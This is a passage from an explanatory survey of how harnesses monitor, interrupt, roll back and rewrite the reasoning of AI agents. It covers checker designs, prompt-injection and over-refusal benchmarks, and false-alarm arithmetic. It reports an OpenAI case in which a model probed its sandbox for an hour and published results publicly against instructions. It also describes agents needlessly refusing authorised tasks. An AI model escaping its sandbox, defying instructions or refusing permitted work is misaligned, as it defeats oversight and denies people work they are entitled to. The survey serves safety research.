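| Pause | Suspends the run until a condition holds or a time limit passes | The agent waits while a program looks for a backup |
| Escalate | Sends the decision to a person or a system with more authority | The user receives the list of folders and decides |
| Narrow | Lets the agent continue with fewer permissions | The agent can delete files only inside the download cache |
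| Modify | Rewrites the plan, query, arguments or result | The harness changes the target from the project folders to the cache |
| Defer | Lets the action proceed only if a condition holds by a deadline | The deletion runs if the current backup finishes within an hour |
| Rollback | Returns to a checkpoint and reverses the actions since then | The harness restores the folders from a snapshot |

Pause and defer look alike, but when time runs out, a paused agent resumes, while a deferred action goes back to the reasoning plane for a new decision. A pause with a time limit is therefore a poor way to protect the project folders, since the deletion could go ahead if nobody answers.

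The six can also follow one another. For example, a person who receives an escalated request can reply by narrowing the agent's permissions. Narrowing is particularly useful when the agent tries to get around a refused deletion by putting it in a script, because the script also fails if all the enforcement planes apply the reduced permissions.

Tallam's list has no separate entry for telling the agent why its plan was wrong. Modify returns the altered plan to the agent as if the agent had written it. The closest equivalent to a corrective prompt would be using Modify to add a note to a tool's result.

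Tallam considers plan formation the most powerful place to intervene, because the whole plan is visible and no step has run yet. Current agent software gives developers the least access to that point. Most systems instead check at the moment of commitment, because the tool call passes through an interface then. By that point, the checker has less information about what the agent was trying to achieve.

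The evidence covers only a small part of this design. Tallam built the core of the policy engine, which reached its decisions in a few microseconds and enforced the limits on delegated permissions correctly in every trial. Tallam has not yet tested the full system with a live agent. Tallam also argues that the six interruptions are enough for every governance decision, but says this isn't a formal proof.

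### Interrupting only when the run is in trouble

A checker that makes an agent reconsider on a fixed schedule interrupts good reasoning along with bad. The supervisor in the *Yunque DeepResearch Technical Report* therefore intervenes when it detects signs of failure, such as malformed tool calls or loops. The agent diagnoses the cause, the supervisor removes the recent failed steps from the context, and the agent then writes a new plan.

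Removing the supervisor lowered the system's score from 78.6 to 69.9 on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that use tools, and from 62.5 to 58.1 on BrowseComp, which tests difficult web research. On a Chinese version of BrowseComp, the score fell from 75.9 to 65.4. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it barely changed (51.7 to 50.5). The supervisor seems to help, but the experiment removed the interruption, the diagnosis and the pruning together, so it can't separate their effects. The developers also hadn't systematically measured how many tokens or how much time the system uses.

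Pruning failed steps from the context makes sense when they were useless searches, but it is dangerous when they changed something. If the harness removes the record of a deletion, the agent's context will still show the deleted folders as existing.

In *AgentTether*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that lets an agent fail, then searches the failed run for the decision that caused the trouble. An analyst model then writes guidance for the next attempt. Giving this guidance once is not enough. In 173 reruns, 99% of the agents followed it at the start, but only 71% were still following it at the fifth tool call and about half at the thirteenth.

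AgentTether therefore supervises the rerun in three stages, which Zhao and colleagues call check, decide and inject.

The check runs at two moments: after a tool has finished but before the agent reads the result, and after the agent has written a reply but before the system accepts it. It looks for four problems:

- the agent repeats the same tool call with the same arguments;
- its action has drifted away from the task and the guidance;
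- it departs from the corrective actions that the guidance calls for, for example by attempting an unexpected destructive operation;
- it has made progress but still hasn't taken a corrective step that the guidance requires.

The drift score measures how much an action differs in meaning from what the agent should be doing. The alarm threshold is 0.35 for destructive actions, 0.55 for gathering information, and 0.50 for most other actions. A separate model confirms high-risk cases, and a running average keeps a single exploratory step from setting off an alarm.

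The decide stage can still withhold the intervention. It requires explicit evidence, spaces interventions apart, avoids repeating reminders, and chooses the least disruptive response. Once the agent has taken all the expected corrective steps, AgentTether does not intervene.

AgentTether corrects an agent by adding a short text to the tool's result or, if the agent was about to reply wrongly, by sending a message in the user's role. The text describes the kind of mistake without giving the exact answer.

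AgentTether runs no checks before a tool call, so it would warn the disk-space agent only after the agent had deleted the folders. It suits mistakes that later steps can repair.

Zhao and colleagues tested it on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and banking. An agent built on Qwen3.7-max failed 123 of 261 tasks on its first attempt. With up to three more attempts, plain retrying solved 43% of these, guidance at the start of each attempt solved 60%, and guidance with interventions solved 69%. Telling the agent only how the evaluator had judged its last attempt solved 39%, slightly fewer than plain retrying. A corrective prompt evidently needs to identify the mistake, and reporting only the failure may lead the agent to work on the wrong problem.

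Most of the benefit from interventions came in banking. Of the 83 banking tasks the agent had failed, interventions rescued 13 that guidance alone did not, and lost 3 that guidance alone had solved. The rescued runs averaged 11.3 interventions and the lost ones 29.3. Zhao and colleagues suggest that repeated alarms around a necessary action can make the agent replan when it should act. This is plausible, but three runs is a small sample, and a run that is already going badly will trigger more interventions anyway. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, interventions raised the banking repair rate by less than 5 percentage points, compared with 12 with Qwen.

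This comparison included only tasks where an earlier run had failed. The results therefore show that interventions can repair failed runs, but they don't measure how many successful runs an intervention would cause to fail.

### When the situation changes while the agent is thinking

A plan can also become wrong while the agent is still writing it. Suppose the user opens one of the old projects while the disk-space agent is writing its delete command. The agent's last observation is now out of date, and a checker that reads only the command cannot detect this.

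*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for computer-use agents, which operate a desktop or browser by looking at screenshots. Its system, NightWatch, uses a small model of 0.8 billion parameters to watch the screen and answer fixed questions, such as whether a dialog box has appeared or whether the button the agent is about to click is still there. The model gives each answer as a probability, which ordinary code compares with a threshold. Su and colleagues divided the work this way because small models read the state of a screen reliably but make poor decisions about it.

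NightWatch can cancel the agent's reasoning when a new event makes it obsolete. It can also discard a click whose target has moved or disappeared. In both cases the agent starts the step again from the current screen. NightWatch also wakes the agent as soon as the screen has settled, so the agent doesn't have to wait a fixed time after each action.

On 49 web tasks where the page keeps changing, NightWatch raised the success rate of an agent built on MiMo-V2.6-Flash from 39.5% to 44.2%. An agent built on a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, stayed at 34.7%. Without the ability to cancel reasoning, the MiMo agent's rate fell to 30.6%. Without the ability to discard actions, the rate fell to 36.1%, and the share of actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%.

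The drop in misdirected actions is the more convincing result, because it directly measures what discarding actions should prevent. The success rates are noisy. When Su and colleagues rebuilt the ordinary loop inside their own controller with the same two-second wait, it scored 33.3%, about 6 points below the original version. That difference is larger than NightWatch's gain. A version that made the same interventions whenever enough pixels changed scored 30.6%, so being able to interrupt did not help when the trigger was crude.

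On 100 desktop tasks from OSWorld-Verified, where the screen mostly stays still, NightWatch interrupted the MiMo agent about once every two tasks and discarded an action about three times in every hundred. The time spent outside reasoning fell by 33%, mainly because the agent woke sooner, but total time fell by only 8%. The success rate was about the same (68.0% against 66.3%). Su and colleagues note that restarting can't help when the screen changes faster than the agent can respond, because each new plan is out of date before the agent can act on it.

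*Engagement Process* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much performance an agent loses by waiting for the end of a step before reacting. In one simulation, an agent patrols a set of checkpoints and has to answer alarms before they expire. An agent that could break off at any moment resolved 90.9% of the alarms, while one that first had to finish its work at the current checkpoint resolved 51.5%.

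In a second simulation, a language model wrote a long workplace document while urgent emails arrived. When it checked its inbox only between units of writing, 53% of the emails missed their deadlines. This fell to 44% when it checked at regular intervals, and to 31% when each email interrupted the writing. The document's score stayed at or above 0.98 out of 1.

Regular checks are sometimes nearly as good as interruption. When the agent had to tutor a student and watch one dish cook, it succeeded with the dish 27% of the time if it waited for the end of a tutoring problem, 92% with regular checks and 94% with interruption. When several dishes competed for attention, it succeeded with the most time-critical ones 75% of the time if it waited, 72% with regular checks and 94% with interruption.

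These numbers depend on the deadlines Li and colleagues chose and on simulated time. In the language-model experiments, they measured that time largely in generated tokens. Interrupting a step helps less when the step is short compared with the deadline. Dividing the document into smaller milestones alone cut missed emails from 60% to 47% for the agent that checked only between units.

For a single delete command, a check at the step boundary comes early enough. But a script that deletes folders one after another for ten minutes is also a single step. To save any of the folders, the harness must be able to stop the script while it runs.

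### Stopping does not undo

If an agent is running a script that deletes folders, stopping the script protects the folders it hasn't reached but doesn't bring back the ones it has already deleted. Restoring the agent's context to an earlier point doesn't bring them back either, since the context is only a record of what happened.

Tallam treats the moment of commitment as the last point at which a harness can block an action. After that, the harness has to compensate with another action. For this, Tallam borrows the saga pattern from database engineering, which splits a long transaction into smaller ones and pairs each with an operation that reverses it. For the disk-space agent, the harness could replace each deletion with a move to a holding folder, which it could reverse by moving the file back, but this frees no disk space until someone empties the folder.

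Some actions can't be reversed. You can't unsend an email, and another company's software may already have acted on a request. Tallam proposes that the policy classify actions beforehand as reversible, partly reversible or irreversible, and require explicit permission for the irreversible ones. Reversing actions is also harder when several agents work on the same files, because undoing one agent's change may damage another's work. Saving an agent's state before each action takes more storage as the agent's context grows.

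OpenAI describes a case in which it reversed a model's action too late. During an internal evaluation, one of its long-running models worked on a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted the results to the challenge's public GitHub page. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used the method, and several later record-setting entries cite it.

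### Delay and repeated work

A check can add a negligible delay or one longer than the action itself. Tallam's coded engine takes microseconds. Su and colleagues' small model takes about a quarter of a second before each action, or 12.5 seconds over 50 actions. A decision model with 27 billion parameters took 7.6 seconds per call in the same role, or more than six minutes over 50 calls. It also did worse at the tasks, since the screen may change before a slow check finishes.

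Correction also discards text that the model has already generated. Su and colleagues compared NightWatch with a method that checks the screen just before each click, after the agent has finished reasoning. With the MiMo agent, that method wasted 15.0 seconds of generation per desktop task, compared with 2.5 seconds for NightWatch.

A correction can save more than it wastes if it prevents many useless steps. Zhao and colleagues found that AgentTether used about 1.20 million tokens per failed task, compared with 1.38 million for plain retrying, even though AgentTether also runs its own models. Compared with guidance alone, interventions used about 4% more tokens and raised the average time per task from 13.5 to 15.6 minutes. This seems reasonable given that they repaired 11 more tasks out of 123.

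### Human attention

Asking a person before every action is less safe than it sounds, because people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. This happens with Claude Code, which asks before it runs a command or changes a file when auto mode is off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem approval fatigue.

Anthropic's usage data fit this account. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Most of those requests may well be harmless, so the low rejection rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But permission prompts protect fewer people than their design would suggest, because many users find them irritating and avoid them. At some point, 62% of users have switched off the prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with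 permission checks bypassed.

Plans are easier for a user to judge than single requests, which also supports Tallam's preference for checking early. A user can see that "delete the old projects" is a bad idea more easily than she can judge the tenth in a series of file commands.

OpenAI's trajectory monitor interrupts the user less often, since it sends an alert only when the run as a whole shows signs of bypassing a constraint. The first version was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since tuned it to reduce needless interruptions. OpenAI doesn't publish the monitor's false alarm rate.

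OpenAI tested its new safeguards, including the monitor, by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. That rating may partly reflect luck, because one miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill, but it timed out before executing.

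### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even an accurate checker interrupts many harmless runs if it checks every step. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of safe steps, and that these errors are independent. The probability of at least one false alarm in a harmless run of 50 steps is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

If its errors are independent, the checker interrupts about 39% of harmless runs. They probably aren't, because a phrase or command that triggers one false alarm is likely to come up again in the same run. False alarms then occur in fewer runs but more often in each, as they did in the runs that AgentTether lost.

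Unsafe steps are also rare, so most alarms are false. Suppose 1 step in 1,000 is unsafe and the checker catches 95% of the unsafe ones. In 100,000 steps there are 100 unsafe steps, and it catches 95. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 safe steps, or 999. The proportion of alarms that are correct is

95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 0.087, or about 9%.

Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm and on the correction. If a person spends one minute on each of the 1,094 alarms, catching each unsafe step takes about 11.5 minutes. That is worthwhile if it prevents the loss of a year's work, but not if the user could repair the mistake in five minutes. The estimate also holds only if the reviewer reads the last alarm as carefully as the first, which approval fatigue makes unlikely when there are ten false alarms for every real one.

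For half of the alarms to be correct, the checker could wrongly flag only about 1 safe step in 1,000. An easier way to raise the share of correct alarms is to check only risky actions. Suppose only 5% of steps can destroy anything, and all the unsafe steps are among them. The checker then examines 5,000 steps, catches the same 95 unsafe ones and wrongly flags 49 of the 4,900 safe ones, so about 66% of its alarms are correct. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because a harmless deletion looks more like a dangerous one than a web search does. Checking only risky actions also leaves the other 95% of steps unchecked, including any in which the agent prepares a later deletion.

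Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that a team at one customer found, in its own analysis, that auto mode had denied at least one action in roughly 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026. If each session had 50 checked actions and every denial were a mistake, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.2% per action. The 10% figure includes both correct and mistaken denials, so it can't establish that the classifier is useful without slowing down legitimate tasks, although Anthropic cites it as evidence of this.

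A second check can filter the alarms before they reach a person or the agent. AgentTether does this with a model that confirms high-risk drift. If the second checker dismisses 90% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real ones, about 100 false and 90 real alarms remain from the 100,000 steps. Nearly half of the alarms are then correct, and the system still catches 90% of the unsafe steps. The improvement depends on the two checkers making different mistakes, but two language models that read the same misleading thought may both be wrong about it.

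## Rewriting the thought before the action

Thought-Aligner, which Jiang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, passes every thought through a small language model instead of using an alarm or threshold. The model either copies or rewrites the thought, and the agent acts on the result. If the model rewrites a thought by mistake, the result is a reworded sentence rather than a blocked command, as long as the rewording keeps the plan intact.

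### One step of the loop

Let hᵢ₋₁ be the thoughts and observations so far. The small model f produces a corrected thought T′ᵢ, and the agent generates a new action A′ᵢ from it:

T′ᵢ = f(I, hᵢ₋₁, Tᵢ)

A′ᵢ = agent(I, T′₀, A′₀, O₀, …, T′ᵢ)

In the disk-space run, the second step goes like this:

1. The agent writes "old project folders can go" (T₁) and a delete command (A₁). The harness runs neither.
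2. The harness gives Thought-Aligner the instruction, the first thought, the list of folder sizes and T₁. It leaves out the commands, because Jiang and colleagues consider the thoughts and observations sufficient.
3. Thought-Aligner returns the corrected thought (T′₁), which proposes clearing the download cache and asking about the rest.
4. The harness discards A₁ and puts T′₁ into the context in place of T₁. The agent generates a new command (A′₁), which clears the cache.
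5. The harness runs A′₁ and adds T′₁, A′₁ and the result to the trajectory.

If the original thought was fine, Thought-Aligner should return it word for word, but the algorithm still has the agent generate its action again.

The new command runs without further checks, so the method depends on the agent following the corrected thought. Thought-Aligner is also never given the command. If the agent had written "run the cleanup script" and nothing earlier in the run had shown what the script contained, Thought-Aligner would have had no basis for correcting the thought, even if the script deleted the project folders.

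### Learning what to leave alone

A model that rewrites thoughts can easily become a nuisance by turning every plan into a warning. Jiang and colleagues tried to prevent this through the training data. They had four large models (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B-A22B, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4) write more than 20,000 instructions covering ten areas of risk, such as privacy, money and data integrity. Each instruction had to be well-meant, possible with the agent's tools, and vague on at least one point. A request to free disk space that doesn't say what can be deleted would qualify.

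The same models then acted out the runs, labelled each thought as safe or unsafe, and wrote a correction for each unsafe one. At least two people reviewed every run. Annotators looked for the earliest unsafe thought and changed it as little as possible.

This gave Jiang and colleagues over 33,000 examples in which the thought is safe and the right output is the same thought, and over 41,000 in which the thought is unsafe and the right output is a minimal correction. They call the training contrastive, but the loss is the ordinary one for imitating a target text Y:

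loss = −log f(Y | I, hᵢ₋₁, Tᵢ).

Training began with the unchanged thoughts. In the correction data the output always differs from the input, so a model that saw only those examples could learn that every thought needs changing. Learning to copy first is meant to make the model leave thoughts alone by default.

Training in two stages worked better than training on all the examples mixed together, even though the second stage contains no safe thoughts and could have overwritten what the model learned in the first. With DeepSeek-V3 as the agent and the larger version of Thought-Aligner, 97.2% of runs were safe and 42.4% were helpful after two-stage training, compared with 85.4% and 35.4% after training on the mixture. The experiment didn't test the reverse order.

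Training matters more than model size. Thought-Aligner has 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions, both built on Qwen2.5. When Jiang and colleagues used the untrained Qwen2.5 models to reflect on the agent's thoughts, only 38.9% and 41.7% of runs were safe, fewer than the 52.8% with no defence. Much larger models without special training also did poorly as rewriters. For an agent built on Llama-3.3-70B, 92.7% of runs were safe with the small version of Thought-Aligner, compared with 72.9% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 49.3% with DeepSeek-R1.

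It is a little odd that Thought-Aligner, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, beats the models that wrote its training examples by so much. The human editing may explain the gap, or Thought-Aligner may have learned a cautious style that scores well on the benchmark.

### Results with six agents

The main tests use two benchmarks. ToolEmu has 144 cases, many of them harmless requests that an agent can carry out in a harmful way. A language model simulates the tools, and a separate call to a language model scores each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness, with 2 or 3 counting as a pass. Agent-SafetyBench has 2,000 cases in 349 environments and labels each run safe or unsafe, but it doesn't measure whether the agent finished the task.

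Each cell gives the percentage without a defence, then with the 1.5B and 7B versions of Thought-Aligner.

| Agent's model | Safe on ToolEmu | Helpful on ToolEmu | Safe behaviour on Agent-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43.1 → 93.1 / 95.2 | 24.3 → 21.5 / 18.8 | 48.0 → 84.9 / 85.6 |
| o3 | 69.4 → 97.2 / 97.9 | 3.4 → 12.5 / 14.6 | 63.1 → 87.8 / 90.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.8 → 91.7 / 95.1 | 35.4 → 42.4 / 44.4 | 34.6 → 86.3 / 87.0 |
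| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 50.7 → 93.8 / 95.1 | 37.5 → 45.1 / 43.1 | 24.5 → 85.8 / 86.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8 → 91.5 / 92.2 | 31.9 → 31.3 / 37.5 | 37.9 → 86.0 / 86.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.4 → 92.7 / 93.1 | 36.1 → 42.4 / 39.6 | 21.1 → 84.9 / 84.9 |

The safety gains are large for every agent, but the changes in helpfulness are much less certain. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 51 helpful runs out of 144 to 61 or 64, and GPT-4.1 fell from 35 to 31 or 27. At this sample size, a rate of 35% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so several of these changes could be due to chance. The o3 figures are even harder to interpret because the platform's safety filters cut some runs short, which made the other defences look safer and less helpful.

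Jiang and colleagues compared Thought-Aligner with an undefended agent and four other defenses. In Self-Reflection, the agent's own model reconsiders each thought and action before execution. GuardAgent checks the run for policy violations, ShieldAgent blocks actions that break a set of rules, and Athena uses a commercial model (here GPT-4.1) as a critic.

The headline result is that Thought-Aligner beats existing guardrails by an average of about 23 percentage points on ToolEmu safety, but that average counts the undefended agent as a guardrail. Without it, the advantage is about 19 points for the small version and 21 for the large one. Compared with the best guardrail for each agent, the advantage is about 12 and 13 points respectively, which is still a good result.

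Athena was at least as helpful as Thought-Aligner with four of the six agents, including GPT-4.1 (38.2% against 21.5% or 18.8%), although its runs were less safe. A developer whose agent can't do much damage might reasonably prefer Athena.

Jiang and colleagues write that safety on Agent-SafetyBench rises to between 80% and 95% across the eight types of risk. In their detailed results, however, cases involving the spread of unsafe information were safe only 44% to 53% of the time with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B.

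### How far to trust the numbers

To save money, Jiang and colleagues replaced ToolEmu's original GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3, which therefore simulated the tools and graded the runs. It was also one of the six agents tested. The gains are similar for the other five agents, so they can't be explained by DeepSeek-V3 scoring its own runs too generously. A bias that applies to all six agents could still explain them, because the grader may give a better score to a run that sounds careful if it reads the thoughts along with the actions. The training instructions also borrowed templates from existing safety benchmarks, so the test cases may resemble Thought-Aligner's training data.

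*MirrorGuard* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem with simulated tools. When a language model alone simulates the environment, it may treat a deleted file as still present or refer to one that never existed. MirrorGuard rewrites the thoughts of agents that operate a computer through screenshots. The researchers, several of whom also worked on Thought-Aligner, generated its training runs in a simulator that keeps a structured record of files and windows, then tested it in real graphical environments.

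MirrorGuard lowered the share of unsafe runs from 66.5% to 13.0% for UI-TARS, an agent from ByteDance, while GuardAgent lowered it to 53.9%. MirrorGuard also wrongly refused 5.13% of legitimate tasks on average, compared with 22.2% for conventional monitoring. These results make it less likely that thought correction works only when a language model simulates the computer, though the evidence comes from the same group.

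Thought-Aligner's reported results differ between tables. For Llama-3.3-70B, its helpfulness on ToolEmu is 42.4% and 39.6% in the main results but 56.3% and 59.7% in the comparison with large untrained rewriters, although the safety rates are identical. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 50.0% and 52.8% for helpfulness as rewriters, so Thought-Aligner is either the most helpful option in that comparison or clearly less helpful than those two, depending on which numbers are right. For DeepSeek-V3, the safety rates also differ between the main results (91.5% and 92.2%) and the training experiment (96.5% and 97.2%).

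**Needless corrections.** Jiang and colleagues report that the 7B version detects unsafe thoughts with 96.3% precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and 95.7% recall, and they take the precision as a sign that it rarely corrects a safe thought. But they describe the validation set as 1,000 examples drawn from the correction data, where every thought is unsafe. False alarms are impossible on such a set, so any model that raised an alarm would have 100% precision. The reported figure is lower, so either the set also contained safe thoughts or they calculated precision differently, and the appendix doesn't make clear which.

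If half the thoughts were safe, the reported figures would mean that Thought-Aligner needlessly rewrites about 3.7% of safe thoughts, or nearly two in a harmless run of 50 steps. That may be tolerable if the rewrites keep the original meaning, but precision doesn't measure whether they do.

The small version of Thought-Aligner takes 0.06 seconds to return a thought and the large version takes 0.11 seconds, not counting the time the agent needs to generate its action again. GPT-4.1 took 1.48 seconds when it served as the rewriter. If it takes about as long to write a tool call, an agent built on GPT-4.1 would spend 74 extra seconds regenerating actions over 50 steps, but only 5.5 seconds waiting for the large version of Thought-Aligner. The harness could avoid most of this delay by keeping the first action whenever the thought comes back unchanged.

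Jiang and colleagues ran further tests with DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B on AgentDojo, where the user's request is legitimate but a tool's output contains an attacker's instructions. The 7B version raised safety from 67.0% to 97.1% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 53.4% to 93.0% for Llama. But the share of helpful runs fell from 64.6% to 34.4% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 77.7% to 31.6% for Llama. These drops are far too large to be noise, and they are hard to reconcile with a general claim that thought correction makes agents more helpful.

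On InjecAgent, a similar benchmark, helpfulness held up much better. With DeepSeek-V3 as the agent, helpfulness rose from 86.4% to 86.7% with the small version and fell to 79.7% with the large one, while safety rose from 69.9% to about 95%. The large version was less helpful than the small one with both agents on both attack benchmarks, so a developer worried about losing helpfulness might do better with the smaller model.

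### A test by another group

The developers released the 7B version for non-commercial use, according to WhitzardAgent's *Thought-Aligner Model Card*, so other researchers can test it. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tests it on tasks designed to separate what looks dangerous from what is forbidden. In one task, the user asks the agent to "inject a fabricated invoice" into a budget log, but the log is in an isolated test environment and the work is authorised. In the paired task, the user politely asks for help preparing an audit, which involves altering a real financial record.

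The first number in each cell is the percentage of risky-looking but authorised tasks the agent completed. The second is the percentage of routine-looking but forbidden tasks it handled safely. The retrained rewriter is the researchers' own 14-billion-parameter model, used in the same position as Thought-Aligner.

| Agent's model | No rewriter | Untrained rewriter | Thought-Aligner-7B | Retrained rewriter |
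|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7 / 99.5 | 46.7 / 87.6 | 32.6 / 99.7 | 57.8 / 99.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.6 / 91.2 | 56.4 / 89.7 | 51.6 / 95.2 | 58.9 / 95.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.7 / 87.2 | 38.9 / 88.6 | 45.3 / 90.7 | 55.6 / 97.0 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 38.5 / 83.5 | 41.9 / 83.9 | 37.3 / 88.7 | 50.8 / 94.1 |

Thought-Aligner made all four agents safer, by 0.2 to 5.2 points. These gains are much smaller than on ToolEmu, partly because the agents were already fairly safe on these tasks. Thought-Aligner also helped three of the four agents complete more authorised tasks. GuardAgent made every agent safer than Thought-Aligner did, but the agents completed fewer authorised tasks with it.

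GPT-5.5's main failure was needless refusal, and Thought-Aligner did little to reduce it, probably because its training data divide thoughts only into safe and unsafe. A thought that refuses a legitimate request counts as safe, so the correct output is an unchanged copy. Yang, Mi and colleagues added a third category, safe but over-refusing, and trained their rewriter to change these thoughts so that the agent resumes the authorised work.

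Across ten agents, the rewriter raised completion of the authorised tasks by an average of 18.2 points and safety on the forbidden ones by 5.4. It had some advantage because its training tasks came from the same kind of task family as the test. However, GPT-5.5's safety over all tasks, including ordinary and openly harmful ones, fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. Its safety on the disguised forbidden tasks didn't change, so the loss came from the other kinds of task and averaged about 5 points across them. Rewriting an agent's thoughts to prevent mistaken refusals may also prevent some justified ones.

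A language model also simulated and graded these runs. People reviewed some of them, and when several people scored the same run from 0 to 3, they gave exactly the same helpfulness score only 49.6% of the time but agreed on the riskiness of the tool calls 91.5% of the time. Small differences in helpfulness are therefore less reliable than equally small differences in safety on this benchmark, and probably on ToolEmu, which uses a similar scale.

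### Adding a sentence to the reasoning trace

Thought-Aligner waits for a complete thought and replaces it. Software that can write into a reasoning trace while the model is producing it can make a smaller change. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) inserts a sentence in the model's own voice, such as "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas", and lets the model continue from there.

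The general method is a function that takes the request and the unfinished trace and returns either nothing or a new version of the trace. The simplest form adds a fixed sentence after a trigger, which can be the start of the reasoning, its end, or a word such as "wait" that often marks a change of direction. Inserting the sentence at the start worked best, so most of the experiments did that.

On 500 prompts with checkable instructions, the added sentence raised the share of fully correct answers by 3.0 to 6.7 percentage points, depending on the model. A second test, SEP, hides an unrelated instruction in the data the model has to process. R1-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, ignored the hidden instruction 34.8% of the time by default, 46.2% with a reminder in the prompt, 50.2% with the sentence in its reasoning trace, and 66.4% with both. Its score on the main task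 hardly changed. The method also increased refusals of unsafe requests by up to 40% on one benchmark.

A reminder sometimes works better in the prompt than in the reasoning trace. With another model, QwQ-32B, the prompt reminder alone did better on SEP than the inserted sentence alone (36.2% against 31.4%), though combining them was again best (43.4%). The researchers attribute the method's success to reasoning models attending more to their own reasoning than to the prompt while they think.

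For the disk-space agent, the sentence might be "I should delete only files that the computer can download again". Adding it at the start of the agent's reasoning needs no training and almost no extra computation. However, the developer has to anticipate the mistake, because the sentence is fixed before the agent begins to reason. Its influence can also weaken as the model writes more text after it.

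### Steering at uncertain moments

Yang, Si and colleagues, in *Test-time Prompt Intervention*, intervene later and for a different purpose. Their method, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, shortens reasoning that goes round in circles. It treats each blank line in the trace as the end of a step and measures how uncertain the model is about the next token y, using the entropy

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y).

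H is zero when the model gives one token all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. At uncertain points, the method generates several possible next steps. One is the step the model would have written without intervention, and others begin with an inserted phrase such as "Okay, moving on" or "Putting it together". The method scores each step on how probable the text is under the model and how much the model's predictions change between its early and final layers, then keeps the step with the best combined score. The researchers treat a larger change between layers as a sign of deeper reasoning.

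On six sets of mathematics and science questions, this cut the reasoning of Qwen3-8B to 50.2% of its original length, while average accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.8%. Results for a DeepSeek-R1 model were similar. The option to keep the model's own next step appears to be important. When the researchers imposed a fixed pattern of phrases instead, accuracy fell on hard problems. When they added an option to conclude early, the reasoning shrank to 33.0% of its original length, but accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 58.6% to 46.5%.

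Neither this method nor Thinking Intervention was tested on agents that use tools. Yang, Si and colleagues mainly target verification steps, which begin with "Wait" or "Let me check", because Qwen3-8B wrote 12.5 times as many of them in its wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems as in its right ones. But hard problems could cause both the checking and the errors. Shortening an agent's reasoning in this way also risks removing a check it needs, such as "Wait, is there a backup of these folders?"

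The results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, suggest a remedy. Adding "Wait, let me verify" to the possible next steps raised accuracy on one measure from 72.1% to 74.3%, compared with 70.2% for the unmodified model. In one case, the model first assumed that burning the British flag is illegal, then corrected itself after the inserted phrase. An agent could use the same phrase before a deletion, since losing a folder is much worse than spending a few extra seconds checking.

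## What it means to preserve useful behaviour

Thought-Aligner's helpfulness scores, which rose for some agents and fell for others, are averages over a benchmark. An average can stay the same while a checker makes ten failing runs succeed and ten successful runs fail. Researchers have to compare individual runs with and without correction to find out whether it preserves useful behaviour. Computer security researchers worked out how to do this for ordinary programs, and much of their theory also applies to agents.

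### Soundness and transparency

A runtime monitor watches a program's actions and steps in when the program is about to break a policy. *Edit automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) judges such a monitor by two standards. The monitor is sound if every run it lets through obeys the policy, and transparent if it preserves the effect of any run that already obeys the policy.

Drábik, Martinelli and Morisset (2012), in *A Quantitative Approach for Inexact Enforcement of Security Policies*, write both standards as formulas. Let σ be the sequence of actions the program attempts, E(σ) the sequence the monitor lets through, and P(σ) the statement that σ obeys the policy. Then

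soundness: P(E(σ)) for every σ

transparency: E(σ) = σ for every σ that satisfies P.

Their version of transparency is stricter, because it forbids any edit to a permitted run, even one with no practical effect.

Either standard is easy to meet alone. A monitor that blocks everything is sound but would stop the agent from freeing any space on the nearly full laptop, while one that allows everything is transparent but would let the agent delete the projects.

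A monitor can meet both requirements only for some policies. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that see only what a program has done so far and stop it when its next step would break the policy. One example policy forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs just two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It switches to the second when the program first reads a file, and then stops the program if it tries to send a message. This works because the violation happens at a definite step and nothing the program does later can make up for it. Such policies are called safety properties, and Schneider proves that these monitors can't exactly enforce any other kind.

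A developer can replace a policy that is difficult to enforce with a stricter one that a monitor can enforce. For example, "delete nothing outside the cache" is much easier to check than "delete nothing the user may need". But Schneider points out that a stricter policy may also stop runs that did nothing wrong, and that the strictest policy forbids every run.

Many sensible policies aren't safety properties. Drábik and colleagues give the example of a hospital that lets staff take a critical action in an emergency before a supervisor has approved it, as long as the supervision follows within two steps. When staff attempt the action, the monitor can't determine whether the supervision will follow, so it has to either block an action that may turn out to be permitted or allow one that may turn out to be a violation. A rule that lets the disk-space agent move a folder if it verifies the copy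 afterwards creates the same problem.

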